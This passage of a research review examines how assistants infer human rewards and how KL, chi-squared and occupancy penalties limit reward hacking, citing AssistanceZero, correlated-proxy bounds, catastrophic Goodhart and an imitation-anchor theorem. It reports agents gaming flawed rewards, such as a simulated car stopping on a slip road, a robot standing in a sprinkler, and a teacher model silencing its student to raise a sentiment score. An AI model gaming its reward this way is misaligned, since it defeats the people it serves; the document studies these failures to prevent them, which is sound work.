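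Habit can help in the same way. If habit doesn't affect the commuter, they cycle every day whether cycling is worth 0.5 more to them than driving or 4 more. With β at 1 and the usual default of 90% driving and 10% cycling, they cycle on 15% of mornings in the first case and 86% in the second, so how often they cycle also shows how strongly they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Boltzmann choice, but the result assumes that the observer knows the person's exact choice probabilities. An assistant that has watched two weeks of commuting has only a rough estimate of them.

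The assistant also needs a roughly correct model of human behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases in behaviour, if chosen to do the most damage, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

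In the KL model, inferred rewards are especially sensitive to the default probabilities of rare actions. Without the annual contract, the new supplier has the highest inferred reward in the weekly shop, at 3. This assumes that habit alone would lead the person to a new supplier in about 1% of weeks. If the correct probability were 3%, the same behaviour would imply a reward of only 1.9, slightly less than for cheaper substitutes, and the assistant should order those instead. The two default policies differ by about one order a year, so a shopping record could easily fail to distinguish them.

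The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the shop had run out of substitutes, ordering the usual basket is no evidence that the person dislikes them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some such mistakes do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the assistant thinks they had, so the assistant updates strongly toward the opposite reward.

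### When help is worse than no help

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens when an assistant acts on the wrong model of a person. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for one of four options, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The assistant sees the request and decides which option to use. Only the person sees whether it paid out.

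The researchers trained some assistants with the correct model of how the person learns. They trained others to assume that the person already knows which option is best and only occasionally makes a mistake. One simulated person usually asked for whichever option had done best so far. The assistant with the correct model raised this person's total winnings by 2.1 payouts, while the one with the wrong model lowered them by 4.0. For four of the five ways of learning tested, the person did worse with an assistant that assumed they already knew the best option than with no assistant.

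A wrong model can do this much harm because the mistake reinforces itself. An assistant that assumes people know what they want may repeat whatever they ask for most often. If an early choice goes fairly well, the person asks for it again, the assistant keeps providing it, and neither finds out that another option is better. A commuter could get stuck on the slow train this way.

The researchers also tried a version in which the assistant could either act or let the person act. The assistant with a correct model first tried all the options so that the person could see how each one performed. It then let the person choose for a while and finally settled on the option that seemed best. A penalty for departing from the person's current choices would discourage the initial trials, so the result gives some support for leaving the penalty out.

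All the assistants in these experiments tried to maximise the person's reward, so the experiments compare human models rather than objectives. The assistants' losses are still relevant to the choice of objective, because an assistant that passed on every request unchanged would neither gain nor lose anything, whatever it believed about the person. Staying close to someone's own behaviour therefore protects against a wrong human model, but gives up the gains from a correct one. The experiments used simple simulated learners, so they don't show how often a real assistant would need that protection.

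### AssistanceZero

The Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closest to a full test of the design the argument recommends. Their human model includes a KL penalty, but the assistant optimises only the shared reward.

The person and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the person can see the blueprint for the building. The pair gains a point for placing or breaking a block if that brings the building closer to the blueprint, and loses a point for a wrong block.

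Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common trial-and-error learning method. Most of its early guesses about the unknown house lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, together with other changes, helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so it could do the work itself.

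Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It uses a neural network with four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head predicts which type of block belongs in each cell.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

AssistanceZero uses these predictions to search a tree of possible futures. It tries an action, samples a likely response from the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses that the goal head predicts. It then continues from the resulting position. After many such simulations, it favours the actions it has explored most, which tend to have the best results. Training then adjusts the policy head to suggest those actions sooner, and fits the other heads to what actually happened.

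The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. They then measured each model's cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to what people did. The piKL models searched for good moves while staying close to an imitation of these players.

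| Human model | Cross-entropy with people building alone | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 17% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The piKL model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of about 14%, while the reward-only model gave them about one in 200,000, assuming natural logarithms. The reward-only model also built far faster than people. Imitation predicted individual moves slightly better than piKL, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly.

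Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and paired it with all the others. Assistants trained with reward-only models did worst overall, and those trained with piKL seemed to do best. This is good evidence that a regulariser can be valuable in the human model even when the assistant's objective has none. (AssistanceZero's training includes other KL terms, but these keep the network close to its own search results and earlier predictions rather than to human behaviour.)

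However, the anchor in these piKL models is observed behaviour, not a default policy. The recorded players could see the blueprint, so the imitation already reflects what they wanted to build. Here, combining search with the penalty mainly makes up for imperfect imitation and doesn't show that a pull toward habit was holding the players back.

### What the Minecraft results support

The piKL human model took an average of 245 building actions per house when working alone. With AssistanceZero's help, it took 179, and slightly more of the house was built. With an assistant that imitated a human helper, it took 241. That assistant built about 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero.

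Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it could remove the rest.

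So an assistant that optimises a shared reward can help real people, even when it doesn't know their goal at the start. But the experiment made the premise about the inferred reward unusually easy to satisfy. The assistant only had to work out which house the person wanted, because its designers had already specified that matching the blueprint was all that mattered and that every block counted equally. The participants were given the same goal. The study therefore couldn't have revealed the harm that might result if, for example, a household assistant wrongly assumed that its user cared only about price.

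The comparison with imitation is also weaker than it appears. After preliminary training on 10,000 simulated games, the imitation-trained assistant learned how to help from only nine sessions with a single expert. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't neglect this assistant, since they tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but one trained on thousands of examples of good help might have done much better.

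Nobody tested AssistanceZero with a KL penalty added to its own objective. The imitation-trained assistant copied an expert helper, whereas an assistant with a moderate α would still have planned for reward while staying closer to the builder's default. The study therefore shows that planning for reward beat one form of imitation, but not whether α should be zero.

### Whether the inferred reward is good enough

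*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies an easier problem, in which the assistant learns the reward after every round and so depends less on inference. If the person and the assistant both follow suitable learning methods, their average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share in general, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. So even with direct feedback, an assistant may not be able to guarantee the maximum reward. A household assistant rarely gets such feedback and has to infer the reward mostly from behaviour.

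*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that behaviour can mislead an assistant even in a simple task. A person and an assistant have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. One of the two possible shapes needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The assistant interprets the person's move as if the person were building alone.

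Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the assistant initially gives that shape only a 20% probability and otherwise expects one block on top and one at the side. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building alone would always do this if they wanted the first shape, and would do it half the time if they wanted the second, so the assistant's probability for the first shape rises only to 33%. It still thinks the second shape is more likely and puts its own block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the assistant would have added one at the side, completing the same wrong shape. The person therefore can't stop the assistant from building the wrong shape, and assuming that they are more rational doesn't help.

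Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by assuming that the person chooses moves partly to inform the assistant. Someone who wanted the mixed shape would start with the top block to make their goal clear, so starting with a block at the side is strong evidence for the other shape. This works in their example, but they didn't test it with human participants, who may not signal so deliberately. AssistanceZero's piKL model could have a similar problem because it plans as if the assistant will do nothing, although its imitation component learned partly from people who had help.

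The assistant could also ask which shape is right. If it assigns a 33% probability to one shape and 67% to the other, adding the top block earns an expected 1.33 points. Knowing the right shape would guarantee 2 points, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the person is less than 0.67 points. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model assistants. Its assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden of asking.

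On a set of household planning tasks, the assistant optimising an inferred reward satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The test was more realistic than the Minecraft one in an important respect, because the assistant had only an estimated reward and its model of users differed from the simulated users it was helping. This is encouraging for assistants that optimise an inferred reward, although more than 40% of preferences were left unsatisfied.

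In a separate question-answering task, users could correct the assistant after it had acted, and it often found no benefit in asking first. By the same reasoning, a shopping assistant could try a cheaper brand of pasta and see whether the person complains. It should be more willing to ask before signing the annual contract, because the contract is binding. But it will expect a benefit from asking only if it is uncertain about the contract's value. If its reward model puts that value at 6 with certainty, the assistant signs without asking.

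## How errors in the inferred reward grow under optimisation

When an assistant signs the annual contract, it relies on an inferred reward that nobody has checked. An assistant that optimises the inferred reward alone tends to rely on unchecked estimates like this one. A penalty for departing from the person's habits can limit the damage from errors in these estimates, but how well it works depends on the kinds of penalty and error.

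### Why a maximiser finds the errors

To infer a reward, the assistant has to estimate how often the person takes an action, which is hard when the action is rare. In fifty weeks, the modelled person orders the usual basket about 28 times and tries a new supplier two or three times. The standard error of the logarithm of the estimated frequency is about 0.12 for the basket and 0.60 for the new supplier. With β at 1, the inferred rewards have the same standard errors. The person has never signed the contract, so the assistant has no frequency to measure for it.

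Maximising an inferred reward makes its errors more harmful. Suppose the usual basket is worth 2, which the assistant knows, and ten unfamiliar suppliers are each worth 1. The assistant's estimate for each supplier has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 4.1 on average. The assistant will therefore leave the usual basket about 97% of the time for a supplier worth half as much. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is strongest when some options have much larger errors than others, as happens when the evidence comes from a person's habits.

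A KL penalty counteracts this growth in errors. Always signing the contract incurs a penalty of 9.21α, so the assistant signs every week only if the inferred reward for signing is far above that of the alternatives.

### If the contract is a bad one

Suppose the contract's true reward is −100 a week, perhaps because the supplier is unreliable and the household can't leave. The other inferred rewards are correct. The table gives the expected true reward per week for each exponent κ, again treating each week as a fresh choice.

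| κ | Chance of signing | True reward if the contract is worth −100 | True reward if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (habit) | 0.01% | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.40 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 44.5% | −43.5 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 97.4% | −97.4 | 5.91 |
| Without limit | 100% | −100 | 6 |

Raising κ from 1 to 2 gains the household 2.2 a week if the estimate is right but loses it 44 a week if the estimate is wrong, so the increase is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad contract is below about 5%. Even at κ = 1, where the assistant copies the modelled person, the household does worse than it would by following habit alone, because the model wrongly predicts that the person would sometimes sign.

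Fifty weeks without signing is only weak evidence that the contract is bad. If the contract were worth 6, the modelled person would sign in only 1.06% of weeks, and would skip it for all fifty weeks with probability 0.59. If it were worth −100, they would certainly skip it every week. The record is only 1.7 times as likely if the contract is bad, so an assistant that began with a 10% suspicion that it was bad should raise that to 16%. The person would have to go 217 weeks, more than four years, without signing before the record became ten times as likely under the bad contract.

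The same record is much stronger evidence against values above 6. If the contract were worth 8, the person would sign in about 7% of weeks and would have only a 2% chance of going fifty weeks without signing. So a habitual person's failure to do something limits how good it could be, but gives almost no evidence about how bad it could be, which is where most of the danger lies.

### A guarantee based on correlation

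In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues asked what a designer can guarantee when the inferred reward is reliable only on familiar behaviour. They start from an anchor policy and look at the states and actions it produces, weighted by its occupancy measure μ0. Standardise the two rewards by subtracting the anchor's average from each and dividing by its standard deviation under the anchor. Call the results z for the true reward and ẑ for the inferred reward. The inferred reward is an r-correlated proxy if

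r = E0[ ẑ · z ] > 0

where E0 is the average under the anchor. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on things the anchor never does. Reward hacking, on their definition, occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the anchor policy itself.

For any policy π that avoids everything the anchor never does, they prove that

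Eπ[ z ] ≥ ( Eπ[ ẑ ] − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

The left side is the true improvement over the anchor, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the anchor's:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ0)² / μ0

The proof is short. Consider the part of the inferred reward that the true reward doesn't explain, ẑ − r·z. It averages zero under the anchor, so its average under π is

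Σ (μ − μ0)·(ẑ − r·z) = Σ [ (μ − μ0)/√μ0 ] · [ √μ0·(ẑ − r·z) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here the first root is √χ². The second is the square root of E0[(ẑ − r·z)²], and this expectation expands to 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². So Eπ[ẑ] − r·Eπ[z] is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

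A designer can't maximise the true reward directly but can maximise the right-hand side. After rescaling, this means maximising the inferred reward minus σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the inferred reward under the anchor. The penalty shrinks as r rises because 1 − r² is the share of the variation in the inferred reward that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and only that share can mislead the assistant. The coefficient of √χ² falls slowly at first. It is 0.95σ at r = 0.3, 0.44σ at r = 0.9 and 0.14σ at r = 0.99.

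(Dividing by r makes it look as if a worse proxy guarantees a larger gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee can be at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², and this limit rises with r.)

### The guarantee applied to the weekly shop

With the default policy as anchor, the inferred and true rewards in the weekly shop agree on 99.99% of what habit would do, but their correlation is only 0.29 because the one disagreement is so large. If we use this correlation in the penalty, the best policy buys cheaper substitutes 90% of the time, tries a new supplier almost 10% of the time and signs the contract in 0.25% of weeks. The true reward rises from 1.20 to 1.84, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.33 of that improvement. With a KL penalty, the true reward never rises above about 1.23, whatever the coefficient.

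The chi-squared penalty does better because it is much larger for extremely unusual actions than for slightly unusual ones. Always signing the contract gives a KL divergence of 9.2, only twice the 4.6 for always using a new supplier. The corresponding chi-squared divergences are 9,999 and 100, so even after taking square roots, the penalty for the contract is ten times as large.

The assistant doesn't know r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a reward model with a small average squared error on the anchor's behaviour must be well correlated with the true reward, but the average must include the contract, weighted by its probability of one in 10,000. If the designer tests the reward model on fifty weeks of habitual shopping, the contract almost certainly won't appear. The two rewards will then agree perfectly and r will seem to be 1, so the penalty vanishes and the assistant signs. An assistant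 that believes r is 0.99 signs in 6.5% of weeks, for a true reward of −3.7.

The theorem has other limits. It doesn't guarantee that a safe improvement exists, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy beats the anchor on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. It also doesn't help with actions the anchor never takes. Finally, the penalty must compare occupancy measures. If it compares only action probabilities at each step, Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for any r below 1, there is a task in which the assistant's penalised score improves while the true reward falls. This holds for KL, chi-squared and a wide family of other divergences, however the designer scales them.

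### What the penalties achieved in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both divergences in five simulated environments, each with a plausible but flawed reward:

- Traffic. A few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The flawed reward is average speed and the true one is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car stops on the slip road for good, so that traffic on the motorway never has to let anyone in.
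- Pandemic. The policy sets lockdown levels, and the flawed reward omits the political cost.
- Glucose. This is the earlier insulin example, in which the flawed reward puts low costs ahead of health.
- Language model. A small reward model provides the flawed reward, and a much larger one stands in for the truth.
- Tomatoes. A robot waters plants in a grid, but standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

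The anchors were mostly imitations of sensible behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving or strategies that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
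|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Optimising the flawed reward alone did much worse than the anchor in every setting, and every penalty prevented most of the damage. The occupancy rows compare states and actions together. Comparing states alone did even better in the pandemic setting, scoring −10.24 with the KL penalty. For language models the two levels are the same, so there is no separate result to report.

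Laidlaw and colleagues report that action-level penalties failed to improve on the anchor in the pandemic and glucose environments. In the pandemic environment, the action-level KL penalty scored −12.20 against the anchor's −12.26, but the difference is no larger than the spread between training runs. In the glucose environment, action-level penalties produced no gain at any coefficient tested, while the occupancy penalties closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4.

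The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than the choice between actions and occupancy, except in the tomato grid. Chi-squared was more reliable, though. With the language model, chi-squared beat the anchor at five of the nine coefficients tested, while KL beat it at two. When another language model compared the trained model's answers with the anchor's, one of the five KL runs won only 12% of the comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won more than half.

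These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward, which a household assistant couldn't do. The assistant's designer would also need a way to measure occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the anchor's and calculated the divergence from that network's output, which requires a lot of simulated experience.

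### Heavy-tailed errors

In the weekly shop, the inferred reward has one bad error of moderate size. A KL penalty has a more basic weakness when a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the inferred reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, a policy can reach any average inferred reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of the reward exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

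An assistant can raise its average inferred reward while staying close to habit by very occasionally choosing an absurdly overvalued action. Suppose that, out of habit, the chance of an action with an inferred reward above t is 1/t³, and that these high values are pure error. Actions above 1,000 then have a default probability of one in a billion. An assistant that takes them 1% of the time raises its average inferred reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. With actions above a million, it can get the same gain by taking them once in 100,000 choices, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. Nearly all of its behaviour is unchanged, so the household gets essentially nothing from the apparent improvement.

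This doesn't work with a light-tailed error. If the chance of the error exceeding t were exp(−t), either version would have a KL divergence of about 10.

The formula for the penalised policy also fails in the heavy-tailed case. It weights each action by exp(R/α), and for a heavy-tailed reward the average of this weight is infinite for every α. The assistant can therefore always find a policy with a higher score, even if α is raised. A chi-squared penalty does discourage the trick, because the two versions above have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

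More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent, and without independence the result can fail even when the errors are unbiased. In one of their examples, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad options, but its errors on middling options are large and average zero. As the assistant accepts only options with higher and higher inferred rewards, its choices become middling ones that the model overrates, and the true reward falls back to the average.

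Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They then searched for texts with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They found no sign of the catastrophe, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

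For a household assistant, the record of past choices offers some protection. If the person could have taken an action in each of the last fifty weeks but didn't, its inferred reward can't be 1,000, because the modelled person would have taken it every time. This doesn't apply to options that have only just appeared. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit on the reward also prevents the problem, but a limit wouldn't have saved the household from the contract. The contract's inferred reward was only 6, and the error was large because its true reward was so low.

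### Whether uncertainty about reward can replace the penalty

Someone could object that these penalties don't correct the errors in the inferred reward. If the inferred reward is wrong, the designer should improve it, or at least have the assistant track its uncertainty about it. An assistant that tracked its uncertainty properly would not need to penalise unusual actions.

In decision theory, this is right. If the assistant knew that the contract was worth −100, it could maximise without any penalty and use the new supplier every week, for a true reward of 3. With the same knowledge and the full penalty, it would get 1.48. Even without knowing the contract's value, a modest suspicion would be enough to stop it from signing. Suppose it assigns probability p to −100 and otherwise expects 6. Signing then beats the new supplier only if p is below 2.8%.

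The outcome depends on the assistant's starting value for p, which habitual behaviour can hardly test. An assistant that starts at 1% will sign, and the person would have to go about 100 weeks without signing before the record alone changed its decision. One that starts at 5% never signs. Both values are consistent with everything the household has done. A few direct questions about contracts would help more than further data of the same kind, which would improve the estimates for baskets and substitutes, where they are already good.

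A guarantee without a penalty would need a reward model that is accurate about everything the assistant could do. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard of this kind, measuring error by its largest value for any action in any situation. If no inferred reward is off by more than some amount, a maximiser loses at most twice that amount, since it can overrate its own choice and underrate the best one. In the weekly shop the largest error is 106, so this bound gives no useful guarantee. The paper's learner also receives a noisy reward after each action and favours uncertain actions in order to learn about them, which would be a poor way to learn about signing a binding contract.

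A designer who doesn't trust any particular p could guard against the worst case instead. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, did this for every reward with correlation r to the inferred one. Each such reward, once standardised, equals r times the inferred reward plus an unrelated part with standard deviation √(1 − r²). In the worst case, the unrelated part counts against everything the assistant does differently from the anchor. Working this out, the assistant should maximise

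r · Eπ[ ẑ ] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − Eπ[ ẑ ]² )

which is a chi-squared penalty again. Uncertainty about reward has led back to a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour. Relative to the inferred reward, the coefficient is now √(1 − r²)/r. This is close to the earlier one when r is 0.9 but more than three times as large when r is 0.3.

They compared this method with the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. The rewards below are relative to the anchor policy, and the true rewards for glucose are in thousands.

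| Environment | True reward, earlier penalty | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6.0 | 6.3 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method has far better worst cases because it trains against them. But it earned about a quarter less true reward in traffic, about a third less with the language model, and also less in the tomato grid. Part of that loss may come from how the researchers chose r. They picked the value with the best worst case, while for the earlier penalty they picked the coefficient with the best true reward, which a designer couldn't observe.

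Part of the gain comes from estimating the divergence better. Liu and colleagues retrained with the earlier penalty but trained the network that estimates the divergence more thoroughly. This change alone raised the true reward to 1.18 in the pandemic task and 6.3 in the glucose task. The results also depend heavily on r. In the traffic task, training with r at 0.9 instead of 0.3 worsened the worst-case result from −268 to about −95,000 when both were evaluated at 0.3.

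Better knowledge of the reward helped. In another version, the assistant knew which features could matter, such as speed and acceleration, but not how much each one mattered, and it achieved a true reward of 16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic. With the language model, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a group of reward models whose disagreements can reveal uncertainty. It improved only slightly on the anchor's true reward and had a worse worst case than their method. An ensemble may be overconfident if all its members learn from the same familiar behaviour, because they can make the same mistake about an unfamiliar action.

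The objection does support basing the penalty on missing evidence instead of unfamiliarity. Suppose the assistant subtracts one standard error from each inferred reward. After fifty weeks, the new supplier drops from 3 to about 2.4 and cheaper substitutes from 2 to about 1.8, so the assistant still correctly chooses the new supplier. The contract has no usable standard error, so the assistant leaves it alone until it has asked about it. However, these standard errors depend on the default policy being exactly right. An error of about one order a year in the default would still be enough to reverse the choice between the new supplier and substitutes.

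## When the default policy is itself learned from human data

In most of the examples so far, the assistant knows the default policy exactly. A real assistant has only a model of the person's habits, fitted to records of what they did. The KL penalty keeps the assistant close to that model, so it protects the person only where the model is accurate.

Suppose the household's assistant learns the default from fifty weeks in which the person shopped purely out of habit and never signed an annual contract. That record doesn't justify giving signing a probability of zero, or even 0.0001. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate that starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, gives 1/52, or 1.9%. The divergence for always signing then falls from 9.21 to 3.95. With the same inferred rewards and α at 1, the assistant signs 68% of the time instead of 1.1%. The divergence grows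 with the logarithm of the number of weeks recorded, so getting back to 9.21 would take about 190 years of shopping.

### Why imitators leave room for things people never do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this weakness is worse in unfamiliar situations and that even an ideal imitator has it. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which starts with many hypotheses about how a person acts, weights each one by how well it fits the record, and averages their predictions. (It predicts what people do rather than what they would do out of habit, but the argument applies to any anchor learned from data.)

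In situations the person has never faced, such an imitator can't rule out many actions that the person would never take, so it gives each of them some probability. An assistant that optimises reward can then find the highest-scoring of these actions and take it every time. Its KL penalty depends on the probability the imitator gave that action, even if the person's own probability of taking it is zero.

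Simple behaviour is especially easy to exploit. An imitator that follows Occam's razor assigns more probability to simple patterns, such as always staying silent, than to complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that maximising reward is also a simple pattern, because a short program can specify it even if carrying it out is difficult. The imitator therefore assigns more probability to pure reward-seeking than to most other things the person would never do.

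Part of the problem is that an assistant can be close in KL divergence to the learned default, and the default close to the person, without the assistant being close to the person. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule, called the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove it with a Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no event. Suppose the person never signs a contract, the learned default signs it 1% of the time, and the assistant copies the default exactly. The assistant's divergence from the default is zero, and the person's is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. But the assistant's divergence from the person is infinite, because the assistant sometimes signs and the person never does, and it would be infinite even if the default and the assistant signed only one time in a billion.

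Training an imitator mainly reduces the person's divergence from the imitator. That divergence is large when the imitator gives low probability to things the person does, but it barely changes when the imitator gives 1% probability to something the person never does. The person's safety depends on the assistant's divergence from the person, and a 1% chance of doing something the person never does has a very large effect on that divergence.

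### A bound that more data barely changes

The main theorem in the paper concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the patterns of behaviour that a computer program could generate, and a program b bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−b). Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Suppose that some event E has just happened for the first time, and that the assistant's reward function is U. Pick any target v below the best expected reward available. Then some policy beats the target while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the episode, is less than

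K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits

Here ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The term in v·ξ is a technical one, included because the program that searches for a good policy uses v·ξ to determine when to stop. All the KL figures above are in nats, and one bit equals 0.69 nats.

The proof takes any hypothesis about the person and adds a clause to it. For the household, the altered hypothesis might be that the person shops as usual until a supermarket opens in the village, and then maximises the inferred reward. The clause lengthens the program by at most the total above. If that is 20 bits, the altered hypothesis starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the supermarket opens, so shopping data from before then can't change the ratio between their weights. When it opens,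 at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight is therefore on reward-seeking from then on. The assistant can copy the imitator without penalty until the opening. If it then starts seeking reward, its total divergence from the imitator is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward function is imperfect and that coming close to its maximum is dangerous, as with the annual contract. If so, a limit on KL divergence can protect people only if it is below the bound. The bound doesn't depend on how much human data the imitator has seen or how careful the people in that data were.

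More data does use up the simplest firsts. Almost everything is new to a baby in its second month, while an adult's new experiences take longer to describe, so K(E) rises with experience. However, the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest first still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. That includes the logarithm, so the growth is even slower than in the contract example. Dates show why, since week 1,000,000 happens only once and takes hardly any longer to specify than week 1,000.

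How much this matters for a real assistant depends on quantities the paper doesn't calculate. K(U) is tiny if the reward arrives as a number the assistant adds up, as Cohen and colleagues suppose. If the altered hypothesis has to specify a learned reward model with billions of parameters, K(U) might be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The assistant could still find a simple behaviour that the reward model overrates, but the theorem wouldn't imply that it would.

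Other measures of distance don't necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. The paper proves that if a designer limits this distance instead, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect. In the weekly shop, a limit of 0.1 would let the assistant sign the contract about 10% of the time even if the person never would. The chi-squared penalty from the work on correlated proxies is stronger, but more shopping data still wouldn't remove the small probability the imitator gives to reward-seeking.

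### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the learned default policy for the teacher.

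The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token for KL divergence. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned much. So they built a cap into the agent, limiting its total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents drifted toward saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that, and the agent only partly managed to keep the student silent.

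GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated Mixtral the better teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7% with the 20-nat agent. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat one 82.3% of the time, so a looser limit made the teaching worse.

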